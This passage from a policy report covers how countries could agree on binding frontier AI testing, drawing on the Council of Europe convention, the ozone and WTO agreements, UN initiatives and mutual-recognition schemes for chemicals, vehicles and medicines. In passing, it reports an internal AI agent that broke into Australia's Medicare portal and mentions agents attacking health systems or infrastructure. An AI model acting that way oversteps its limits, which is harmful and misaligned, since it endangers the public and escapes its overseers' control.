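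A treaty also gives inspectors no rights in countries that have not joined. If the United States stayed out, the treaty's inspectors could not demand entry to a data centre in Texas. The European Commission can demand access to a model without such a treaty, because EU law applies to companies that sell in the EU.

A treaty could help more with secrecy. Institutes are reluctant to share their most sensitive findings, such as the details of a test on biological weapons. A treaty could bind members to protect one another's secrets and give them a legal basis for sharing material when domestic rules might otherwise prevent it. This seems the best argument for making a testing agreement binding, although two countries could get much of the benefit from an information-security treaty between themselves.

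Reassuring rivals depends even more on what members can check. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Middle powers have the milder worry that a neighbour will test a developer's models leniently to win its investment. If each institute had to hand over full records and let others rerun a sample of its tests, the others could detect this leniency with or without a treaty.

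### The Council of Europe's convention

The best evidence of how governments behave when asked to accept binding rules on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law.

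The organisation had set up a preparatory committee five years earlier. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiations partly from interviews. The European Commission and the United States dominated them. Commission officials slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022, because the EU was still writing its AI Act and wanted the two texts to be compatible. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023.

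American officials had no comprehensive domestic AI law to guide them, so they pushed for broad principles and for a treaty covering only governments' use of AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them in asking for flexibility on private companies. The European Commission and many EU countries accepted a looser text, hoping to attract more members and knowing that the AI Act would bind them anyway. Campaign groups warned that the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force.

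Countries that join the AI treaty published by the Council of Europe (2024) must adopt or maintain measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, protect democratic processes, and ensure adequate transparency, oversight and accountability. They must also require testing before a system is first used, where appropriate. The treaty's rules on scope leave large gaps for frontier models.

| Activity | What a member must do | Consequence for frontier testing |
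|---|---|---|
| Use of AI by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the convention | Covers a ministry that uses a frontier model |
| Other private activity | Address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by "other appropriate measures" | Each country decides how much to ask of developers |
| Protection of national security | Nothing under the convention, although international law still applies | A government can keep security-related tests outside the convention |
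| National defence | Nothing | Excludes military models |
| Research and development on systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Excludes most training, but arguably not a test in which an agent breaks into a real health system |

The row on private activity matters most for developers. Each country must declare which approach it will take, and can change its declaration at any time. Norway has chosen to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Companies could therefore face quite different rules under the same treaty.

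Ratification has been slow. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and enters into force a little over three months later, according to the website of Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. The EU is not a member, so it does not count towards the three. Even if four more countries had ratified on 23 October, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

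Of the eleven countries outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the treaty, only Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed it. Australia is among those that have not. Schwab and colleagues point out that no country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee in 2025, after the text was final. The EU had accepted a less demanding treaty to attract members, but two years after the signing ceremony no other party had completed the process of joining.

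Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two likely reasons for the delay. Governments may need parliamentary votes, legal reviews or new domestic rules before they can ratify. They may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, the members' forum that would start work once the convention was in force. The forum could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the text and monitor how members applied it. Over time, its expectations could limit governments' choices at home.

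Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. A country that has signed does have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but that duty is weak and would not require a government to test anything.

Negotiators could reduce the delay by requiring only two or three ratifications, or by letting countries apply the treaty provisionally while their parliaments consider it. Neither would solve the underlying problem that most middle powers have no binding law on frontier testing. The EU could ratify the convention first because it already had a detailed AI law that met the requirements. A testing treaty would probably have to wait for most middle powers to write their own laws.

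### A framework with technical annexes

Another common objection is that a treaty on AI would be out of date before it entered into force. This is a problem for any treaty that puts technical details in its main text, because members usually have to ratify an amendment much as they ratified the original.

A framework convention avoids some of this by keeping lasting duties in the main text and leaving details to later documents. The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention recognises that further instruments may supplement it on specific issues, so members could in principle add one on frontier testing. If they used a protocol, each country would have to ratify it separately. A technical annex is faster if the treaty lets members amend the annex without ratifying every change.

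The ozone treaties combine both methods. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) sets general duties to cooperate, and the Montreal Protocol (1987) limits particular chemicals. Members can tighten the limits on a chemical already listed by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change binds every member six months after formal notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. Some shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, under which a technical change takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object.

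A testing treaty could work in much the same way. The main text would oblige each member to require an independent test before a developer offered a frontier model in that member's market, and extra safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold. One annex would define the threshold and another would set out the testing method.

The threshold would have to name the test exactly, because the same model can score very differently on two sets of hacking tasks, as the Network found. If an annex required extra safeguards at "50% on a cyber test", the choice of tasks would decide which models were covered. Any named set of tasks will also age as models improve and as the answers leak into training data. Members could then revise the threshold as follows:

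1. Several institutes report that new models have seen many of the tasks during training, so a high score no longer proves skill.
2. A technical committee runs the old tasks and a new, unpublished set on the same older models, which had not seen either. It finds that models scoring 50% on the old set score about 20% on the new one, and proposes 20% as the replacement threshold.
3. Governments have 90 days to object.
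4. If fewer than a third of them object, the new threshold binds every member six months later.

These numbers are only an illustration. National regulators could apply the new threshold without another vote in parliament, but only if national law referred to the treaty's annex. If a country had copied the old figure into its statute, its parliament would have to amend the statute.

Thresholds based on computing power need revision for a different reason. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that better algorithms and data let developers train increasingly capable models with the same amount of computing power. These models could therefore stay below a fixed threshold.

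One fair democratic objection to this procedure is that parliaments would be accepting future rules they had not seen. The main text can limit the problem by letting the annexes change tests and scores but not create new duties or penalties. Members could also let a country that objects opt out, but then they would no longer all share the same standard.

Nine months is still a long time when developers release new models every few months. The Network, which has no binding rules to amend, moved from principles to detailed guidance in about five months. A treaty could sensibly put thresholds in an annex, since extra duties depend on them, and leave most of the testing method to guidance that institutes can revise as they learn.

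### Treaties to limit development

Some proposals would go much further than testing and limit what anyone may build. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States published a full draft agreement in November 2025. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, but neither government wrote or endorsed the draft.

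The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for its strictest rules. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computing power the ban would allow. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the limit on computing power.

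Members could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changes so that the coalition can act quickly. This is a faster way to amend a treaty than the ozone model, but middle powers would be subject to limits set by two other governments. The council could later admit countries with significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

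Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but they argue that leaders should have a plan ready in case they come to see the danger as urgent. They want every country included because they think a partial ban would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers how an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap the computing power used for training would end. An expiry date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the last months preparing a surge. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might be unwilling to leave that decision to it. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe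 development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A testing treaty largely avoids the problem of how to end, because members can keep testing for as long as developers release models.

A third proposal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but does not specify a treaty text. It was launched during the UN General Assembly session that began in September 2025, and by July 2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including fifteen winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The lead organisers come from The Future Society and CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Call. The organisations that signed include Z.ai, even though it has not kept the promise it made at Seoul.

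The campaign gives examples of possible red lines without endorsing any in particular. Some concern uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern behaviour, such as the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Governments would need a test to know which agents had that ability, so shared testing would be useful even to people who consider it inadequate. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call meets the campaign's demand.

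In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling, among other things, for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). But The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* suggests that the exemptions in the Council of Europe's convention are a bad sign for a binding UN treaty. It compares the likely difficulties with those of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which is in force but has not been joined by any nuclear-armed country.

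### Why a test is easier to check than a ban

A regulator can check that a developer has had a model tested by asking for the test records, which identify the model version and the evaluator and include transcripts and scores. The regulator can also rerun part of the test and compare the results. The developer has a reason to cooperate because it cannot legally sell the model without proof of the test.

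Inspectors have to establish that nobody anywhere in the world has trained a forbidden model, and a single hidden data centre could be enough to train one. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the coalition find existing AI chips, track the production of new ones and monitor how their owners use them. The coalition would combine intelligence gathering, records of power use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and ordinary companies.

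They think this is feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make. Even if they are right, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. No middle power could arrange that for data centres in the United States or China without those governments' consent.

Testing has its own verification problems. A regulator can confirm that a test took place without knowing whether it was a good one. It must also confirm that the model on sale is the one the evaluator tested, with the same safeguards and tools. The advantage largely disappears for models that developers use internally, because the developers are not asking to sell them and outsiders may not know they exist. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model of this kind. A duty to test during development would need some of the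 same tools as a ban, such as reports of large training runs and protection for whistleblowers.

### Does voluntary practice harden into law?

Supporters of non-binding agreements often argue that the legal form matters less than what people do. Hodes, cited by Schwab and colleagues, predicts "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments lead to shared assessments and similar standards, and eventually to market expectations that work like regulation. If this is right, governments can start now and leave the law until later.

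The G7's Hiroshima Process is a useful test of the claim. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which organisations explain how they apply the code. Twenty took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They all answered the same questions about how they assess risks, test and secure their systems, and handle incidents, and the OECD published their answers.

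This helped governments that had previously had to compare documents in different formats. But the framework produced descriptions of testing rather than test results. The companies wrote these descriptions themselves and could leave out confidential or embarrassing details. An institute in Kenya or Canada could use the answers to decide what to ask a developer, but not to judge whether a model was safe.

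Some evidence suggests that voluntary practice can become law. EU and Californian rules now build on the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. The Council of Europe's preparatory committee surveyed existing voluntary guidelines before concluding in 2020 that a binding instrument would complement them. In each case, a legislature or a group of governments had to decide to write the practice into law.

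Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that definitions of general-purpose AI are concentrated in guidance and strategies, where precision has the fewest consequences. They also found that three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define the term. The technical content that a testing law would need has therefore mostly stayed in documents without legal force.

Franklin (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, wants middle powers to replace voluntary commitments with mandatory rules for every developer operating in their territory, especially on transparency and incident reports. Governments can do this without a treaty. Franklin also hopes that a later US administration might join safety principles that other major countries had already accepted. That would require a text specific enough to join, but the text would not have to be binding at first.

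For testing, the most practical order is for countries to agree on methods in a non-binding text, write the duty to test into national law, and negotiate a treaty once several of them have similar laws. The treaty could commit them to keep those laws and give their institutes a legal basis for exchanging sensitive results. Ratification should also be easier because they would have less domestic law left to change, as the EU did with the Council of Europe's convention.

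## Should an agreement start with a few countries or with all?

A small group of countries can agree on shared testing quickly and work closely, but its rules may suit only its members. A process open to every country gives poorer ones a voice, but usually takes longer and produces weaker promises. A group can also start small and admit others later, so its rules for admitting them matter almost as much as its choice of founders.

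### The case for a small group

Each additional government can make agreement harder because it has its own laws and companies to protect. The Council of Europe took five years to produce its AI convention, while the Network's ten members agreed on detailed testing guidance within months. Guidance is easier to agree on than a treaty, but the small membership probably helped too.

A small group can also choose members with similar institutions. The Network's testers could correct one another's errors because each team could read the others' code, but a government with no evaluators would have had to accept the results without checking them.

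Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small, because each additional recipient of a sensitive result could leak it. Six governments can inspect one another's security arrangements, which would be unrealistic for all 193 UN members.

Finally, members can keep some benefits for themselves, such as full test records, early warnings of incidents and the loan of specialist staff. This gives other countries a reason to join and accept the same duties. However, non-members still get the main benefit, because if members' tests lead a developer to fix a flaw in a model it sells worldwide, everyone gets the safer model.

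The most serious objection to starting with a few countries is that a few rich ones would write the rules for everyone else. If the founders make up a large market, developers will design their models to pass the founders' tests, and those tests may not cover the languages and dangers that matter elsewhere. Founders can reply that they are setting conditions only for their own markets, and that other countries would be no safer if nobody tested. That reply works only if countries that join later can change the rules.

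### The case for starting with everyone

A universal agreement would have more legitimacy because the countries that live with the risks would help decide how to test for them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

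An agreement with more countries would also leave developers fewer places to release untested models. If only some countries require tests, a developer can release an untested model in the others, and an agent running there can still attack a hospital's computers in a country that requires testing.

The usual objection to a worldwide agreement is delay. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, responded to the Call for Control by warning that such an agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the US government should instead use prison sentences or fines in the billions to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks.

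Broad membership can also weaken what countries promise. Before the New Delhi summit, Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported that analysts thought strong pledges were unlikely because the agenda was wide and earlier summits had produced vague promises. They were right, since the summit's declaration consists of voluntary principles.

Supporters of a universal process can reply that governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate. Spielkamp's remedy also depends on authorities in Brussels and Washington, so Barbados or Ghana would have no say in which cases those authorities pursued. Schwab and colleagues cite Chatham House researchers who think meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If they are right, even a slow UN process is worth having before the crisis, because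 it would give governments an institution to build on.

The reply is weaker on what countries would promise. No broad AI text has yet set a measurable limit on risk, and there is little reason to expect a negotiation among 193 governments to produce the first one.

### Waiting for critical mass

A critical-mass agreement is a compromise between the two approaches. A few countries negotiate it, but it takes effect only once its members account for a set share of a market. The World Trade Organization's 1996 Information Technology Agreement (ITA), which abolished tariffs on products such as computers, semiconductors and telephones, worked this way.

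Its negotiators needed the rule to deal with free riders. A WTO member that abolished a tariff had to abolish it for imports from every other member, including those that had offered nothing in return. The WTO's *15 Years of the Information Technology Agreement* (2012) traces the rule to a 1962 law that let US negotiators agree to especially deep tariff cuts only on goods for which the United States and what is now the EU together supplied 80% of world exports.

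Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States did most of the bargaining over which products to include. On 13 December 1996, fourteen participants signed, counting the EU's fifteen countries as one. They accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in the products. The agreement required about 90% by 1 April 1997, so the founders had to recruit others, and twelve more had joined the process by the end of March. Documents reprinted in *World Trade Organization* (1997) show that by 2 April participants had approved 25 schedules, the lists of tariff cuts that each promised to make, covering more than 92% of trade. The first cuts followed in July.

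Membership kept growing, and the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* later counted 82 participants with about 97% of trade. Tang, in *Information Technology Agreement (ITA)*, attributes the growth mainly to three causes: countries such as China and Vietnam joined as part of their negotiations to enter the WTO, some Latin American countries joined through trade deals with the United States, and the EU itself expanded. A testing group would have few such ways to bring in new members.

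The ITA also shows how hard it can be for countries that join late to change an agreement. In January 1997 at least five governments, including Malaysia and Norway, asked to add products that mattered to them. The four original negotiators refused because they feared upsetting the balance they had struck among themselves. Developing countries did get longer to phase out some tariffs. Everyone also agreed to a review of the product list that would take effect on 1 January 1999, but members did not expand the list until December 2015.

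A testing agreement could use the same mechanism with a different measure, such as the share of frontier developers' revenue earned outside the United States and China. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 60% and the founders hold 45%. They pass laws requiring the same tests, but with no start date. When two more countries join, with 9% and 8%, the total reaches 62% and all the laws take effect together. No country has to impose the tests alone and risk being the only market that developers abandon.

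However, a high threshold gives the largest markets a veto. Tang's figures show that the EU, the United States and Japan each supplied more than a tenth of world exports of ITA products in 1996, so the agreement could hardly have reached its 90% threshold if any one of them had stayed out. The EU might well have similar power over an AI threshold. Members would also struggle to calculate their share. Customs offices record shipments of computers, but for AI models a government would probably need sales figures from the developers.

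Waiting is also riskier for safety than it was for tariffs. The delay while the ITA's founders looked for members kept computer prices a little higher, but a similar delay in a testing group would leave models unexamined. Countries could avoid much of this risk by sharing methods and incident reports immediately and applying the threshold only to market-access conditions.

### The UN route

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of the UN's two permanent bodies on AI, assesses the evidence on opportunities and risks. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026 and that Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel could help countries agree on which dangers to test for, as the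 International AI Safety Report does.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share lessons, under a General Assembly resolution quoted in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. This is good evidence that earlier meetings had left out many governments, although attending a discussion is very different from setting rules.

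On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Guterres asked countries to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not do all this alone.

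Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said of the proposal three days earlier, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions. The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome for the summit either, and it ended with a call to action.

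This modest aim makes the deadline more plausible. Experts could agree on common terms and on how to make assessments comparable within a year, especially if they started from the Network's guidance. Independent oversight is much harder. Without a treaty or regulation, an overseer could examine a model only with the developer's consent or under national law.

An AFP report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. This criticism applies more to a future treaty than to Gill's framework, which any country could adopt without the United States or China. A more immediate problem is that Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor, whom the UN had not chosen by the day after the summit, will inherit a deadline that Guterres set.

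### Who was missing when countries wrote the earlier texts

African and Asian governments have good reason to distrust agreements that others have drafted. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. Five were Latin American, and most of the rest were wealthy OECD members. Africa and most of Asia had no part in it.

Other texts had wider support, but it was still uneven. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and the Philippines signed at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. The first signatories of the Call for Control included only two African countries, Kenya and South Africa, and none from South or East Asia. Signing a finished text also gives a government less influence than helping to write it. At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said small states often had no chance to contribute to the rules that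 affect them.

This affects the quality of the tests as well as their fairness. The UN panel's brief on building AI capacity, published the day before the summit, reports that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It recommends that countries test systems in their own languages to find where they fail. The Network's experience supports this, since Kenyan testers knew to write fraud tasks around M-Pesa.

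Many governments do not have the people or equipment to take part, even when invited. Gill said many countries lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere or prepare for cybersecurity breaches. He cited the World Bank's finding that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A country with no such team could have nobody able to act on a warning about a dangerous agent.

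Mottley also wanted small states to have some control over the models they buy. She agreed, when asked, that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. On its own, Barbados would have little chance of getting a large developer to accept this. A group that made it a common condition could help, so small states have their own reasons to join a group that starts without them.

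### How a small group could avoid being a closed one

The easiest safeguard is open accession, under which the founders would publish the conditions for joining and admit any country that met them, without giving existing members a veto. Because some countries will not be ready to handle secret material, the group could offer two levels of membership. Associates would report incidents and receive non-sensitive results, while full members would also run tests and see sensitive records. To avoid repeating the ITA's long wait, the founders could set a date on which the common tests expire unless all members, including new ones, have reviewed them.

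Shared facilities would help countries that cannot afford an institute. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN-supported network for building AI capacity already has 27 centres of excellence in five regions (WAM, 2026), and some of them might host test teams. Chips would be most useful for testing open models, which anyone can download. To test a closed model that runs on its developer's own computers, a regional centre would mainly need skilled staff and the developer's permission.

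Governments also need money to take part. Paying for a country's experts to work on the tests for several years, starting before the founders settle the first version, would help much more than paying only for flights to a summit. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building that could cover these costs. A pooled fund would be better than money from a single rich country, because recipients might hesitate to disagree with their only funder.

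These measures would cost money and slow the founders down a little. Without them, a small group would find it hard to justify setting tests that other countries may later have to adopt.

### Which group could start?

Several existing groups could take on the work. The figures for the two calls are UN or French government counts from late November 2026.

| Starting group | Size | Main advantage for testing | Main weakness |
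|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Call for Control | 32 countries and the European Commission | Their leaders have publicly asked for mandatory testing | Many have no institute to run the tests |
| Signatories of the Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Developers have made promises in the same text | The text does not ask for mandatory testing, and developers would help set their own rules |
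| The Network | Nine countries and the European Commission | Members have already tested models together | It cannot set rules, and Kenya is its only African member |
| The G7 with partners | Seven countries and the EU, plus guests | Leaders meet regularly and already have a reporting framework for developers | It has no poorer members, and the United States could block a decision |
| The EU with partners | 27 countries, plus any that align their rules | The European Commission can legally demand access to models | Partners would be following rules they did not write |

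The signatories of the Call for Control have the broadest political backing for mandatory tests, but most would depend on a few members to do the testing. The EU can act on a bad test result, but its partners would get no vote in its decisions.

The Network is the best place to start the technical work, because its members are already used to checking one another's tests. To go further, they would need a separate political agreement, which not all of them would have to join. The natural founders are the members that had signed at least one of the two calls by 10 November, which is all of them except South Korea and the United States. Together they have experienced evaluators and, through the EU, one set of enforceable powers. South Korea would be an obvious addition, since it has a law on advanced models.

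This group would still be too narrow to represent Africa or most of Asia. Its founders could invite more countries from both regions to help write the first tests, and could pay for those countries' experts. They could also offer the results to the UN as a starting point for its framework.

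## How do countries accept one another's tests in other fields?

If some of the Network's members set common tests, each would still have to decide how much to rely on the others' results. Governments already face that choice with chemicals, vehicles, secure IT products and medicines, and have settled it in four different ways.

### Data, certificates and decisions

One country can accept another's test data, certificates or decisions. Data are the results and records of a test, which the receiving government interprets for itself. A certificate is a finding that a product meets a named standard, and a decision is permission to sell the product. Accepting a foreign decision takes the most trust, because the receiving government no longer judges for itself whether the product is safe enough.

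Chemicals regulators in different countries accept one another's test data but decide for themselves what to allow. In 1981 the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the binding rule behind its system of Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains that members must accept safety data from one another "for assessment purposes" if the laboratory followed two sets of OECD rules. The Test Guidelines describe how to run each type of test, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, records and reports its work. Canada therefore cannot demand a second toxicity study merely because the first took place in Japan, but it can interpret the results more cautiously and ban a chemical that Japan allows. According to the OECD, all 38 of its members and seven other countries take part.

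Vehicle regulators accept one another's approval decisions under a 1958 UN agreement. Its members write common UN Regulations, each covering a part or system such as brakes or lights, and each country chooses which ones to apply. When one member approves a product under a regulation, all other members applying that regulation must allow it onto their markets. The current text, published by the United Nations (2016), forbids them to ask for "any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". They may keep different national rules, but only as an alternative route to approval.

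Buyers of secure IT products, such as firewalls and smart cards, often look for a certificate based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. Countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates within limits. The standard's seven assurance levels reflect how thoroughly the evaluator examined a product. The first worldwide arrangement, from 2000, covered levels up to four. Since 2014, countries have had to recognise a certificate only up to level two, unless it is based on requirements that the participants developed together for that type of product, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency.

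The lower limit was chosen for practical reasons. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* called for comparable, reproducible and affordable results, and for recognition at a level that everyone could achieve. At higher levels, evaluators examine a product's design in more depth and rely more on their own judgement. A smaller European group recognises higher levels for certain kinds of product under a separate agreement (SOG-IS, 2010).

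The national medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom work together in the Access Consortium, but none has to accept anything from the others. A company submits its application for a new medicine to at least two of them, and they coordinate the assessment (*Access Consortium New Active Substance (NAS) Work-Sharing Initiative*, from the Australian regulator, the TGA). Typically, each agency reviews part of the evidence and comments on the others' reviews. Each then decides under its own law whether to approve the medicine.

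### One lorry part, from test to acceptance abroad

The vehicle agreement includes a sample approval number, `E4*58R00/00*0004*02`, which makes it possible to follow a part through the system. "E4" stands for the Netherlands, and "58R" for UN Regulation No. 58, on the bars under the back of lorries that stop cars from sliding beneath them. This is the fourth approval that the Netherlands has issued under the regulation. A bar with this number would have gone through the following steps:

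1. The manufacturer applies to the Netherlands alone, sends drawings of the bar, and supplies as many samples as the tests need.
2. The Dutch approval authority chooses the version of the bar likely to perform worst, and records its reasons.
3. A technical service, which is a test body designated by the authority, runs or supervises the tests in Regulation 58.
4. The authority checks that the factory can keep making bars identical to the approved type. It will repeat this check at least every three years.
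5. If the bar passes, the authority issues the approval number and the manufacturer marks each bar.
6. Other countries that apply Regulation 58 accept the bar without testing it again. They can ask the Dutch authority for the information behind its decision.

The manufacturer must tell the Dutch authority about any later change to the bar. If the change is unlikely to make the bar noticeably less safe, the authority only updates the paperwork. If the change needs further tests, the authority issues an extension. The "02" at the end of the number means the Netherlands has extended this approval twice.

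Suppose inspectors in another member country then find that bars on sale there are too weak to meet the regulation. They report this to the Dutch authority, which must get the fault corrected and immediately inform every other member. Any of those countries may ban the bars in the meantime. If the manufacturer has not fixed the problem within three months, the Dutch authority must suspend or withdraw the approval. It can allow up to three more months, but only if no other country applying the regulation objects.

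### Checks, mistakes and updates

| Arrangement | Who checks the testers | What happens when a member errs | How the standards change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals data | National authorities inspect laboratories and audit studies | Other countries can reach their own conclusions from the data | The OECD continuously reviews its guidelines |
| Vehicle approvals | The country that designates a test body assesses it, and reviews the assessment at least every three years | The issuing country must correct the fault or withdraw approval | Members vote, then have six months to object |
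| Common Criteria certificates | National certification bodies supervise laboratories, and participants assess one another's certification bodies | A certification body can lose its standing with the others | Technical communities write and revise requirements for each type of product |
| Access medicines reviews | Partner agencies comment on each review | Other agencies can still refuse the medicine | Agencies publish common guidance where they have agreed on an approach |

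OECD members took on a duty to accept one another's test data in 1981, but did not agree until 1989 that each of them must set up a system of laboratory inspections and study audits. According to a Government of Canada document on laboratory practice, the 1989 decision also limited the earlier duty, so that members had to accept data only from countries that had created a monitoring authority. This gave governments a strong reason to pay for inspectors, because their chemical companies might otherwise have to repeat tests abroad.

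The vehicle agreement has stricter rules on who may test, but it leaves each country to enforce them. Test bodies must meet international laboratory standards and be free from outside influence. A manufacturer can test its own products only if a regulation allows it and the manufacturer has formal accreditation. However, manufacturers choose where to apply, so they may prefer a country with lenient testers. This is harder to exploit when a regulation is unclear, because the approval authority must then consult its counterparts in other countries and give them fourteen days to reply.

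The Common Criteria arrangement is the easiest to join for a country that has no testers, because "certificate consuming" participants accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus has done so since August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Under an earlier version of the arrangement, published by Common Criteria, a country could also refuse to recognise a certificate if it wanted the product for handling classified information.

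Updating a vehicle regulation takes at least half a year. Members applying the regulation must first approve the change by a four-fifths majority of those voting. The change then binds all of them unless more than a fifth object within six months. A country that disagrees with the change can stop applying the regulation by giving a year's notice.

A country can also provisionally approve an invention that the existing tests do not fit, for its own territory, if it shows that the product is at least as safe as the regulation requires. Other countries may accept this approval but don't have to until the members have voted on it. If the members agree, the first country must also propose an update to the regulation so that the exemption becomes a common rule.

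Technical requirements for IT products can change through a less formal process. In late 2025, for example, one Common Criteria community proposed changes to its tests for drive encryption and took public comments through GitHub.

### What have these arrangements saved?

The best figures on savings come from the chemicals system. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry about €309.5 million a year, after deducting costs of €8.4 million. The figures are based on surveys from 2018. The OECD also estimates that companies use about 32,700 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals.

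Pesticides account for roughly two-thirds of the gross savings. Companies introduced an average of eleven new pesticides a year in each region, and spent about €21.5 million on testing each one, or €236.5 million in total. They typically sold a new pesticide in 3.5 regions. The OECD assumed that without common rules, each region after the first would have refused 35% of the data, so companies would have had to repeat those tests:

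€236.5 million × 2.5 further regions × 35% ≈ €206.9 million

Nobody can observe how much data countries would have refused without the system, and the 35% comes from a survey of companies that benefit from it. The OECD considers 35% conservative, because regulators would probably be reluctant to accept so much data produced by methods unlike their own. If the true figure were 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, which is still seven times the cost of the whole programme.

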